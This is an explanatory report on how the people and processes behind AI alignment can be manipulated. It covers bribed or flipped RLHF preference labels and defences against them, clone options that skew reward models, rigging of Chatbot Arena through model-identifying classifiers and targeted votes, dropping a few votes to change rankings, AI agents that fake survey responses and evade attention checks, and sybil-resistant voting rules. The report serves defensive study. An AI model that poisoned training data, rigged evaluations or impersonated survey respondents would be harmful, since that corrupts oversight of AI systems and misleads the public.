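Having several people judge each comparison offers limited protection if the developer simply pools their labels. In synthetic tests by Kusaka and colleagues, the share of labels the attacker had to buy hardly changed, and the attack became more precise. In the formality example, ten judges per comparison would let the attacker flip nine of the ten labels on the last comparison, achieving exactly the nine-tenths of a flip that was impossible with one judge. The attacker has to buy more labels, but only in proportion to the number the developer pays for.

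Taking a majority vote on each comparison first can favour an attacker who can choose which labels to buy. If three judges agree, bribing two of them reverses the result, so using three judges instead of one triples the developer's costs but only doubles the attacker's.

Majority voting does better if the developer assigns comparisons at random. If 10% of annotators take bribes, they will form a majority among three judges in only 2.8% of comparisons. If honest annotators always agreed, majority voting would reduce the influence of bribed annotators whenever they made up less than half of the pool. But InstructGPT's contractors agreed only 73% of the time, and one bribed judge can decide the outcome when two honest judges disagree. At that rate of disagreement, bribed judges would decide another 6.6% of comparisons. The total of 9.4% is only slightly below the 10% they would decide if each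 comparison had a single judge.

With only one judge, the developer has nothing to check a label against. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies this case and notes that the learner cannot remove corruption by repeating the question. The training method must instead rely on an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, which someone supplies in advance.

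A developer can also cap how many comparisons each annotator judges. With 400 equally busy annotators on HH-RLHF instead of 40, an attacker would need at least 14 of them to control 5,600 labels, up from two. The attacker would have to recruit more people, any of whom might report the offer, but the cap doesn't change the share of bad labels that training can tolerate. The developer would also have to hire and train more annotators. And the number of comparisons is a crude measure of influence, since the annotator who judged the tenth formality comparison had more power than one who judged the other nine. A better cap would limit the total feature differences in the comparisons each person judges.

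### Training methods that expect bad labels

Other defences allow for some bad labels and limit the harm they do. The share of bad labels these defences can withstand depends mainly on who picks those labels.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, give guarantees for any corrupted share below one half. They measure harm as the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, and prove that the part due to corruption grows at most in proportion to the corrupted share. The best earlier bound grew with the square root of that share, so at 1% corruption the factor falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Collecting more data does not shrink this part of the loss, which also depends on how well the comparisons cover good behaviour.

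In their model, however, the corrupted labels are chosen at random. This fits annotators who take bribes and then receive comparisons at random, but not a briber who targets the most influential comparisons. If 10% of labels were corrupted at random, the important label in the formality example would have a 90% chance of being left intact. Some earlier work assumed an even weaker attacker. *SquareχPO* (2025) describes one such method, a version of direct preference optimisation that protects only against random flips at a known rate.

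In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can inspect the data and alter any ε share of the comparisons, including the responses. Their method looks for the rewards that best explain the most consistent 1 − ε of the data and ignores the rest. In two of its three versions, it then builds a set of plausible reward functions and trains cautiously against all of them.

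The guarantee depends on how varied the comparisons are. If they vary enough in every feature, the loss grows roughly in proportion to ε, the corrupted fraction. Under weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or fourth root of ε. For 1% corruption, these factors are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that grow with the number of features.

The strongest guarantee also requires a measure of this variety to be at least five times ε, which is very demanding for a language model. In the simplest case, where a response counts as a single step and its feature vector has length at most 1, the measure cannot exceed 4 divided by the number of features. With 4,096 features, the guarantee holds only up to about 0.02% corruption, or 31 comparisons in HH-RLHF. The weaker guarantees avoid this limit but allow larger losses. Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in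 a simulated grid world and describe language models as future work.

### Removing the comparisons most worth buying

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had earlier studied whole flips, published a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method ranks the comparisons by how much a flip could change training and removes the top *K*, where *K* is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight instead. Neither version identifies which labels are bad.

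With *K* = 1, the method would remove the tenth comparison in the formality example. A single flip could then change the total by only 0.1 instead of 1, but the developer would lose the comparison with the most information about formality.

The guarantee limits how far up to *K* flips can move the model from the one that clean data would have produced. It fails if there are more than *K* flips. Formally, *K* can be any number smaller than the size of the dataset, but the limit loosens as *K* grows. Like the attack results, the guarantee assumes fixed features.

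The main test used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of them. Yang and colleagues describe this share as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each trained model's choices among 100 candidate responses were from those of a model trained normally on clean data. "Most influential" means that the attacker flipped the labels with the largest possible effect, and "targeted" means that the attacker chose flips to reach a particular model. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

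| Training method | Random flips | Most influential flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary direct preference optimisation | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing the top *K* | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removing the top *K*, with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for changes in the population | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

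Removal alone worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that the method removes. It did worse than no defence against the targeted attack. That attacker chose flips for their direction as well as their size, so only 42% of them were among the comparisons removed, and the developer lost a lot of good data. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone had already reduced it to 0.130. WDPO did slightly better than either, although it was designed for a different problem.

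The correction for random flips was the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, where it resulted in nearly four times the distance of ordinary training. A developer who mistakes bribery for carelessness could therefore do more harm by applying the correction than by training without it.

A developer also has to guess *K*. When Yang and colleagues set the method to expect 30% flips in clean data, removal alone moved the model by 0.018. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 20% or 30% targeted flips, removal with the penalty kept the model closer to the clean result than ordinary training did. With 5% flips, it left the model further from the clean result on all three. On Stanford Human Preferences, the distance was 0.030 with the defence and 0.015 without it. These distances aren't comparable with those in the table. The defence did more damage than the bribes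 at 5%, since the targeted attack was far from reaching its goal.

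## Can the choice of options decide the outcome?

Someone who chooses which options annotators compare can change how a model behaves without changing any annotator's judgment. In the 60–40 vote between policies A and B, making B win took 11 bribes or 21 fake accounts. Under the Borda count, adding one option is enough to make B win.

### A slightly worse copy

Suppose somebody adds B2, a copy of B with a small flaw. Everyone prefers B to B2, and nobody changes how they rank A against B.

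| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 60 | A | B | B2 |
| 40 | B | B2 | A |

B now wins with 140 points, against 120 for A and 40 for B2. Each of A's supporters still ranks A one place above B, which puts A one point ahead on that ballot. But each of B's supporters now ranks B two places above A, because B2 is between them, which puts B two points ahead. A still wins under plurality, with 60 first places. A also beats both rivals 60–40 head to head, so the Condorcet rule, which is immune to added options, still elects A.

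The same thing happens in RLHF if annotators compare all pairs equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B2, an average of 70%, while B2 averages 20%. With only A and B, the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. Adding B2 puts B ahead by 0.31, and the fit then predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although 60% choose A.

More copies can overturn larger majorities. One flawed copy is enough for B to win if fewer than two-thirds of annotators prefer A, and two are enough if fewer than three-quarters do. With nine, B wins even when 90% of annotators prefer A.

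The flaw in B2 matters because if annotators could not tell B from B2 and chose at random, B's average would rise only from 40% to 45%. A single copy works here only if more than 80% of annotators prefer B to it, so an attacker would do better to add a clumsy version of the favoured response than a perfect duplicate.

Under plurality, an attacker who wants B to win would copy the rival, A, instead. If A's 60 supporters split evenly between A and a near-identical A2, each gets 30 votes and B wins with 40.

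### Independence of clones

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a standard that rules out both tricks. Options form a set of clones if no voter ranks any other option between them, as with B and B2 above. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set wins, or whether some member of the set wins.

Instant runoff meets this standard, as do Schulze and ranked pairs, apart from details of tie-breaking. Borda and plurality fail it. Copeland also fails it, although it elects A in the example. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie. Adding an exact copy of B gives A a second win and C a second defeat, so A wins alone.

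Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent systems first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, and that fitting rewards to those verdicts gives the Copeland order instead of the Borda order. That would defeat the attack with B2, but copies could still decide the result when majority preferences form a cycle.

Procaccia and colleagues had to change Tideman's standard to apply it to RLHF, because annotators rarely rank complete lists and training uses the scores of all responses, not just the winner's. In their version, two responses are approximate clones if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text) are close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy leaves every existing reward almost unchanged and gives the copy almost the same reward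 as the original. The standard applies only when the recorded win rates match those of the whole population, because otherwise a new response may add useful data.

The ordinary fit fails even with exact copies. In the proof by Procaccia and colleagues, three groups of annotators, with 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, disagree about responses *a*, *b* and *c*. Their choices are somewhat random, as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Response *b* beats *c* in 64% of comparisons, while *a* beats *c* in only 45%. Duplicating *c* therefore helps *b*:

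| Average win rate | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three responses | 53% | 50% | 47% |
| With a second copy of *c* | 51% | 54% | 48% |

These averages count a response as winning half its comparisons with itself. The highest reward moves from *a* to *b*, even though the duplicated response was neither of them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because language models write most of the responses that annotators compare, and they tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. The number of copies therefore partly reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote them.

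### Giving copies less weight

A developer can merge exact duplicates before training. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because, with any cut-off for similarity, two responses just inside it would be merged while two just outside it would be kept separate. Procaccia and colleagues therefore give each response a weight that changes gradually as responses become more or less similar. They divide the space of possible responses into regions, each containing the points closest to one of the collected responses, and use the size of a response's region as its weight. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared.

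In an illustration by Procaccia and colleagues, the space is a square and three responses sit at its corners, with weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When a fourth response is added close to the third, those two together hold 42% of the weight, and the first and second hold 34% and 24%. If every response counted equally, the addition would have raised that corner's share from a third to half. The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, and Procaccia and colleagues proved that it is robust to approximate clones such as this pair.

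They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and then played three types of annotator with different tastes. One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons of these descriptions. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions that focused on restaurants, which were similar to the food ones. The simulated population mostly preferred art to food, so adding the restaurant descriptions gave art more comparisons it was likely to win. With the ordinary fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards hardly changed between the datasets.

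The test shows that copies can change a trained reward function, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Procaccia and colleagues note that answers to the plain prompt might not fall into such distinct categories. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison.

The method has a more serious limit when the copy, B2, is flawed. Suppose A has half of the weight, and B and B2 have a quarter each. If annotators choose at random between B and B2, the weighted win rates are 55% for A and 45% for B, the same as before B2 was added. But if everyone prefers B to B2, B's rate rises to 57.5% and B still wins. The weights only raise the share of annotators who must prefer B to B2 for B to win, from 80% to 90%.

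This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that people value similar responses similarly, so annotators split almost evenly between two near-identical responses. Text can violate that assumption. An answer with one wrong digit may be very close to the correct answer in the embedding, yet nearly every careful annotator would reject it.

The protection also depends on the embedding. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. An attacker who knew the embedding could write copies that make the same point but are far apart in the embedding, and each copy would receive the weight of an original answer.

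### Who chooses the pairs

A developer can also change the result without changing the list of options, by changing how often annotators compare two of them. Suppose the list contains A, B and B2, and annotators compare A with each of the others 300 times. They all agree on which of B and B2 is better. The ordinary fit still gives A the highest reward if they compare B with B2 fewer than 100 times, and B the highest reward if they compare them more than 100 times, even though their preferences are the same in both cases.

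Missing comparisons cause a different problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the example of raters who compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. It finds that a model fitted to these comparisons ranks the answers correctly within each group, but that the comparisons barely determine which group should score higher. If a developer never asks raters to choose between two kinds of answer, other features of the training will determine which kind scores higher.

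In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove how bad the choice of pairs can make the outcome. They define distortion as the best average value that any permitted model could give people, divided by the average value that the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means that people get half of what was possible.

One of their examples has three responses. Most people value *c* highly, *a* slightly and *b* not at all, while a tiny minority values only *b*. Annotators see *c* far more often than the other two, so the fitted scores of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how they do against *c*. Both usually lose to *c*, but the minority's support can be enough to put *b* ahead of *a*.

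This would be harmless if the model could learn to answer *c*, but the starting model may almost never write *c*, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model may keep it that way. The trained model must then answer *a* or *b*, and it answers *b*, which hardly anyone wants. The distortion can grow exponentially with how reliably people choose the response they value more. Gölz and colleagues note that filling the list with copies of *c* and comparing all pairs equally often would have the same effect as oversampling *c*.

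If the developer may choose pairs freely, the damage has no upper limit. The proof uses three equally large groups and a chain of responses. Each new response leaves the best-served group with nothing and raises the value for each of the other two by less than half of what that group lost. Two of the three groups gain, so the new response wins more than half of its comparisons with the previous one, but the average value falls. Repeating the step brings the average arbitrarily close to zero. If annotators mostly compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward is highest for the last response, which is also the worst.

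These are worst cases, built to make RLHF fail, and nobody has measured how much value ordinary sampling loses. Gölz and colleagues still worry about Arena, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Choosing by lottery

An alternative to scoring responses separately is a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the options so that an option drawn with those probabilities wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. As *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes, such a lottery always exists, even when every option loses to some other. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, as A does in the 60–40 example with or without B2.

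The majority preferences of the 23 voters who produced four different results under four voting rules form a cycle. A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11, each proportional to the margin between the other two options. The lottery ties with A on average, for instance, because it loses by 1 vote when it draws B (probability 7/11) and wins by 7 when it draws C (probability 1/11). Adding an exact copy of C would at most split C's 1/11 between the two copies.

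Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer, so it does not need to place all responses on one scale. The language model then plays against versions of itself and learns to write responses that win. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) proves that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random and training does not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

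They also tested it on a problem with the same structure as the one with B2. A small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, had to name a favourite colour. Three-fifths of a simulated population preferred blue to red to green, and the rest preferred red to green to blue, so green ranked just below red for everyone. The data consisted of 2,048 comparisons. RLHF trained the model to answer "red" almost every time, but "blue" when the researchers left green out. A Nash-learning method produced "blue" almost every time in both cases. When preferences formed an even cycle, Nash learning gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one of them arbitrarily.

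Nash learning also has stronger guarantees against badly chosen pairs. Gölz and colleagues proved a limit on its distortion that holds however the developer samples the pairs, as long as every pair can appear and there is enough data. If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1% of the time, the limit is about 2.34, so the model provides at least about 43% of the best achievable average value. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower limit that holds for every number of options.

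Nash learning has drawbacks too. A model that follows a lottery may answer the same question differently on different days, which could be hard to defend if the question is about someone's legal rights. Nash learning also lets a clear majority win every time. In the 60–40 vote, the model would always follow A, whereas random dictatorship would follow B or its copies 40% of the time, with or without B2. Training against an opponent that keeps changing is also more complicated than training on a fixed reward.

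Even the resistance to copies is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change the lottery however close they are to the original. If A has all the probability and someone adds a near-identical A2 that 51% of annotators prefer to A, all the probability moves to A2. This does little harm if the two texts mean the same thing, but it matters more if the attacker's goal is the small difference between them, such as the name of a recommended product.

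### Options that nobody writes

None of these methods can choose an option that is missing from the list. If nobody proposes A in the 60–40 vote, B wins, even though most people would have preferred A. Checking the ballots later would not reveal the problem, because nobody could vote for A.

In RLHF, a language model usually writes the options, so any answer it never produces gets no votes. The reward function can still score an unseen answer based on similar ones, and a developer can look for missing answers by sampling from several models or asking people to write some. But if the starting model hardly ever writes an answer, the training penalty also makes that answer hard to learn, however highly the reward function scores it.

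Public consultations can let participants add their own options, which makes it harder to leave options out. But it also lets people flood the list with copies, so someone has to remove or merge proposals. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI shows how many decisions that involves. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI system should follow. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people can agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and submit their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

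The organisers wrote the first statements to show participants what a rule might look like. They also removed submissions that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible. After the vote, they selected statements with broad support across Polis's opinion groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training.

Most of these steps have a good reason. On Polis, people judge each statement separately, so a duplicate does not directly change how many of them agree with the original. It does use up their attention, which is limited, since the votes come to only about 34 per submitted statement. Duplicates would matter more in training. Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic used, has a language model compare two responses according to a written principle, and its original version drew a principle at random for each comparison. Without merging,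 an idea that appeared in three wordings would therefore have had three times the influence of an idea that appeared once.

When merging statements, the organiser also chooses which ones express the same idea and which wording will represent them. A narrow rule against medical misinformation and a broad rule against harmful advice could count as duplicates, and keeping only one would change what the model learns. Deciding that a statement is "technically infeasible" also takes judgment, and the developer is best placed to decide but also has the most to gain from interpreting the term broadly. There is no public evidence that Anthropic misused these powers, and the company published the statements and votes, so outsiders can repeat the selection with different choices.

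Researchers have studied a similar problem in elections where each party must nominate one of several candidates. A group of similar statements is like a party, and the wording kept from it is the nominee. Schlotter and Cechlárová (2025), in *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules*, proved that under the Copeland rule it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of nominees lets a given party win, even with three voters and at most two candidates per party. But an organiser with ten groups of two wordings each could try all 1,024 combinations.

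OpenAI kept more control over the options in its 2025 survey about the Model Spec. The company supplied the prompts and several model-written responses to each, and participants ranked the responses and explained their choices. The fixed list prevented participants from adding copies of an option, and they could use their explanations to object to all the responses. But a view that none of the responses expressed could not win a ranking, so it could influence the Model Spec only if OpenAI noticed it in the explanations and acted on it.

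## Can fake or hand-picked participants swing the result?

In the 60–40 vote between policies A and B, B could win if somebody added 21 supporters of B or removed 21 supporters of A. Outsiders usually have to add voters, because only the organiser can leave judgments out of the count.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

Researchers worked out how to rig Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes.

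Hiding the names may not stop visitors from favouring a particular model, because models have recognisable wording. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared in an answer. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified a target model with more than 95% accuracy in most cases.

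They then simulated an attack using the site's past votes. The attacker votes for or against the target model whenever it seems to be one of the two being compared, and otherwise abstains.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

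The attacker submits more than 60 prompts for every vote because the target rarely comes up. Even so, Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost only about $440 if the site had no defences, and nearly all of that would go towards building the classifier.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can also raise a target model's rank by voting on prompts where the target doesn't appear. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change a third model's score. Suppose the target's closest rival gets its score mostly from wins over model X. If the attacker votes against X whenever X appears, X's score falls, the rival's wins over X count for less, and the rival's score falls too.

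In the main simulation, the attacker cast 20,000 votes to promote target models that started at about 92nd place out of 129. Voting only in a target's own contests raised it by about four places on average, while voting in every contest raised it by about ten. A target rose five or six places even if it never appeared in the new contests. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a smaller test with 25 models, where the attacker used an imperfect classifier to identify them, the average gain was three to five places.

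### What the defences cost

An attacker pays for the classifier, user accounts and each prompt or vote. Sites can do little about the first cost, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues looked for ways to raise the other two. Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, and limiting activity per account means the attacker needs more accounts. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, moving from second place to first would take 450 accounts. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20 each, or $99,000 for the same move. Ignoring repeated prompts would not stop a developer who had hidden a recognisable mark in its own model's text.

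The site already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and further bot checks. Its operators told the researchers they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Spotting dishonest voters by their choices is harder. A statistical test can catch someone who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but not someone who follows the public ranking in those contests. The site could try to catch these voters by publishing slightly inaccurate scores, but this would make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues found that such a test also caught one of their stronger attacks. When the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, the detection rate dropped to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

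They also tried discarding every new vote against a strong favourite. Even when the filter removed all votes against models with an expected win rate above 70%, the attacker gained six or seven places. Such a filter would be a poor choice for a survey of values. If 75% of people had supported a policy in the past, it would discard every new vote from the other 25%, and the survey would show unanimous support.

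Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that none of these defences stops an attacker who can afford to hire real people. Each hired person would have a genuine account and could behave normally most of the time.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

An organiser who chooses which votes to leave out may need to drop very few to change the result. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. With 57,477 votes there are about 1.65 billion possible pairs to remove, so trying them all is impractical. They instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the scores to check the result. This took less than three minutes on a personal computer for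 a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

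These numbers are enough to change the leader, but an even smaller set might exist, because the method can miss one.

The two Chatbot Arena votes recorded losses by a version of GPT-4 to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing the two votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Upsets like these have the most influence because, in a Bradley-Terry fit, a result pulls on a model's score in proportion to how unexpected it was. A loss to an equal opponent pulls the score down with a strength of 0.5, while a loss that had a 5% chance pulls it down with a strength of 0.95.

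The two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, so a swap in their ranking is weak evidence of which was better. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did better because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also has only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them. Still, an organiser has many defensible ways to clean a dataset, such as removing very short prompts or very fast votes, and in a close race one of them may happen to remove the two votes that decide the ranking.

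### Survey respondents who do not exist

Developers who survey the public about an AI system's values may also face fake participants. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys, described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. The agent has an assigned age, education, income and home state, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

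The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also declined 97.7% of tasks chosen to be easy for AI but hard for people, such as reciting the US Constitution. When told to favour one party, it changed its answers about candidates but still reported its assigned party affiliation. Balancing a sample by age, region or party would therefore not keep such agents out, because an attacker can give them whatever characteristics the survey needs.

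Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), each would have cost five cents, so 52 would have cost $2.60. If 1,000 people in a public consultation split 51–49 on a principle, 21 fake responses for the losing side would reverse the result.

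But the attacker must first get the fakes into the survey. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objects that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time, and that others cannot repeat Westwood's test because the agent's code has not been released. One co-author works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but the objection is reasonable. Westwood notes that a fake needs an account and an invitation, and that the risk varies between survey panels.

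In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to various AI agents and to participants on seven platforms. Five of their 12 detection tests separated people from agents well. These five looked for unnatural typing, responses to instructions hidden from human readers, abilities that few people have, and signs of automated browsing. The table shows the results for the in-person group and four of the platforms.

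| Source of participants | Failed the best single test | Failed at least one of five |
|---|---:|---:|
| In person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Failing a test does not prove that an AI agent answered, since real people sometimes paste text or look things up. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen them, which suggests that detection is less hopeless than Westwood's results implied. One designer knew the tests in advance and produced an agent that was never caught, although it did not try to evade the browsing check. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1.

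Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too expensive for someone who completes surveys for money. It is still cheap for someone who wants to change a poll's result. The 52 responses needed to do so in the most robust of Westwood's seven polls would cost $324, at $6.23 each.

### Who gets in and whose answers count

The survey by Zhang and colleagues also shows how much an organiser's choices can matter. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 0.86 among people surveyed in person and 2.33 on MTurk. After the researchers removed everyone on MTurk who had failed a test, the average there fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result. An organiser could have raised the rating by recruiting on MTurk and keeping every response, or lowered it by recruiting elsewhere or using stricter tests.

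In this case the removals probably made the result more accurate, since the removed participants approved of AI agents and were suspected of being AI agents themselves. But whoever sets the threshold also decides how many real people to exclude. On Prolific, using five tests instead of one quadrupled the share of participants who failed. People who dictate their answers might fail a typing test more often than others, and their views may also differ.

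Developers have the same power when they hire annotators. OpenAI, for instance, used a screening test to choose its contractors for InstructGPT. Suppose a developer gives such a test to the 100 people in the 60–40 vote, and 60% of A's supporters pass but 95% of B's. That leaves 36 supporters of A and 38 of B, so B wins. Even a test that mentions neither policy could unintentionally favour one side, for example if people score higher for flagging the same answers as the developer's own staff.

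A developer can also discard judgments after collecting them. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang et al., 2026), builders of alignment datasets treat disagreement between annotators as noise and leave out the examples where it occurs. This removes the cases where people's values conflict, so the remaining data overstate how much people agree. A developer could limit its discretion by publishing the screening rules before collecting any data and releasing the results both with and without the discarded judgments.

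### Why voting rules cannot simply ignore extra votes

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter can ever gain by casting additional votes under other names. Strategyproofness does not guarantee this. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but a voter can raise an option's chance of winning by casting extra ballots for it. In the 60–40 vote, 20 fake supporters of B raise B's chance of winning from 40% to 50%.

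In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer identified every voting rule that is false-name-proof, treats all options alike and never leaves a voter better off for not voting. Each of these rules has a fixed probability, possibly zero, of picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a fair coin between them if voters disagree.

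Fake participants are useless under such a rule because they can't create unanimity, only break it. Real votes are nearly useless too, since a 99–1 vote ends in a coin toss just as a 60–40 vote does. Even if everyone ranks A first among three options, A wins at most two times in three, because the rule may draw the other two. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) shows that no rule that avoids chance, treats all options alike and always gives a definite result can meet even a weaker version of the two requirements.

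The same paper describes a result by Fioravanti and Massó (2024) for choosing any number of items from a list, such as principles for a model's constitution. They assume that a voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on which others are chosen. Among rules that treat the items alike and allow every possible outcome, only two are both strategyproof and false-name-proof. One adopts an item if at least one voter supports it, and the other adopts it only if every voter does. A single hostile participant could therefore insert any principle under the first rule or block any principle under the second.

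These results assume that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer) studies the case where they have a price. Suppose that each extra account costs $1 and that winning is worth $100 to a voter. If one vote can change the chance of winning by at most one percentage point, buying an account never makes a profit. A rule could start at 50% and add a point for every vote in A's lead. A would then win the 60–40 vote with a probability of 70%. A lead of 50 votes or more would guarantee a win, so a clear majority in a large electorate would get its way.

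The protection works only if nobody has too large a stake in the result. A company that would gain $10,000 from B's victory could buy 70 accounts for $70 and make B certain to win. Arena's defences raise the price of an account, which lets a rule respond more to real votes, but the price has to rise with the largest stake anyone has in the outcome.

### Making change harder when fakes are likely

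Computer scientists call fake identities sybils. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon designed voting rules that tolerate a limited share of sybils by favouring the status quo, the arrangement that stays in place if no proposal passes. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) explains that these rules aim to stop sybils from changing the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, while still letting genuine voters change it even if the sybils object.

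For a proposal to replace the status quo, the required majority follows from simple arithmetic. If a share σ of the votes is fake, a proposal could receive all of those votes and half of the genuine ones without having majority support among real people. It should therefore pass only if its share of the vote exceeds

$$\sigma+\frac{1-\sigma}{2}=\frac{1+\sigma}{2}$$

The required majority rises by half a percentage point for every point of suspected fakes. If all the fakes vote against a proposal, the genuine voters have to make up the difference:

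| Share of fake votes | Share of all votes needed | Genuine support needed if all fakes object |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |

Under a supermajority rule designed to guard against fake votes, even unanimous genuine voters cannot pass a proposal that the fake voters oppose once a third of the votes are fake. An organiser who treated everyone who failed a detection test as fake could not use this rule on MTurk, where 41% of participants failed. On Prolific, where 6% failed, the rule would require a 53% majority.

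Conitzer's result does not apply to this rule because the rule does not treat all options alike. Extra votes can still tip a close decision, but as long as the suspected share is not too low, they cannot impose a change that most real people oppose. They can, however, block a change. If A is a proposed replacement for B and an attacker adds 21 supporters of B to the 60–40 vote, A needs more than 71 votes and has only 60.

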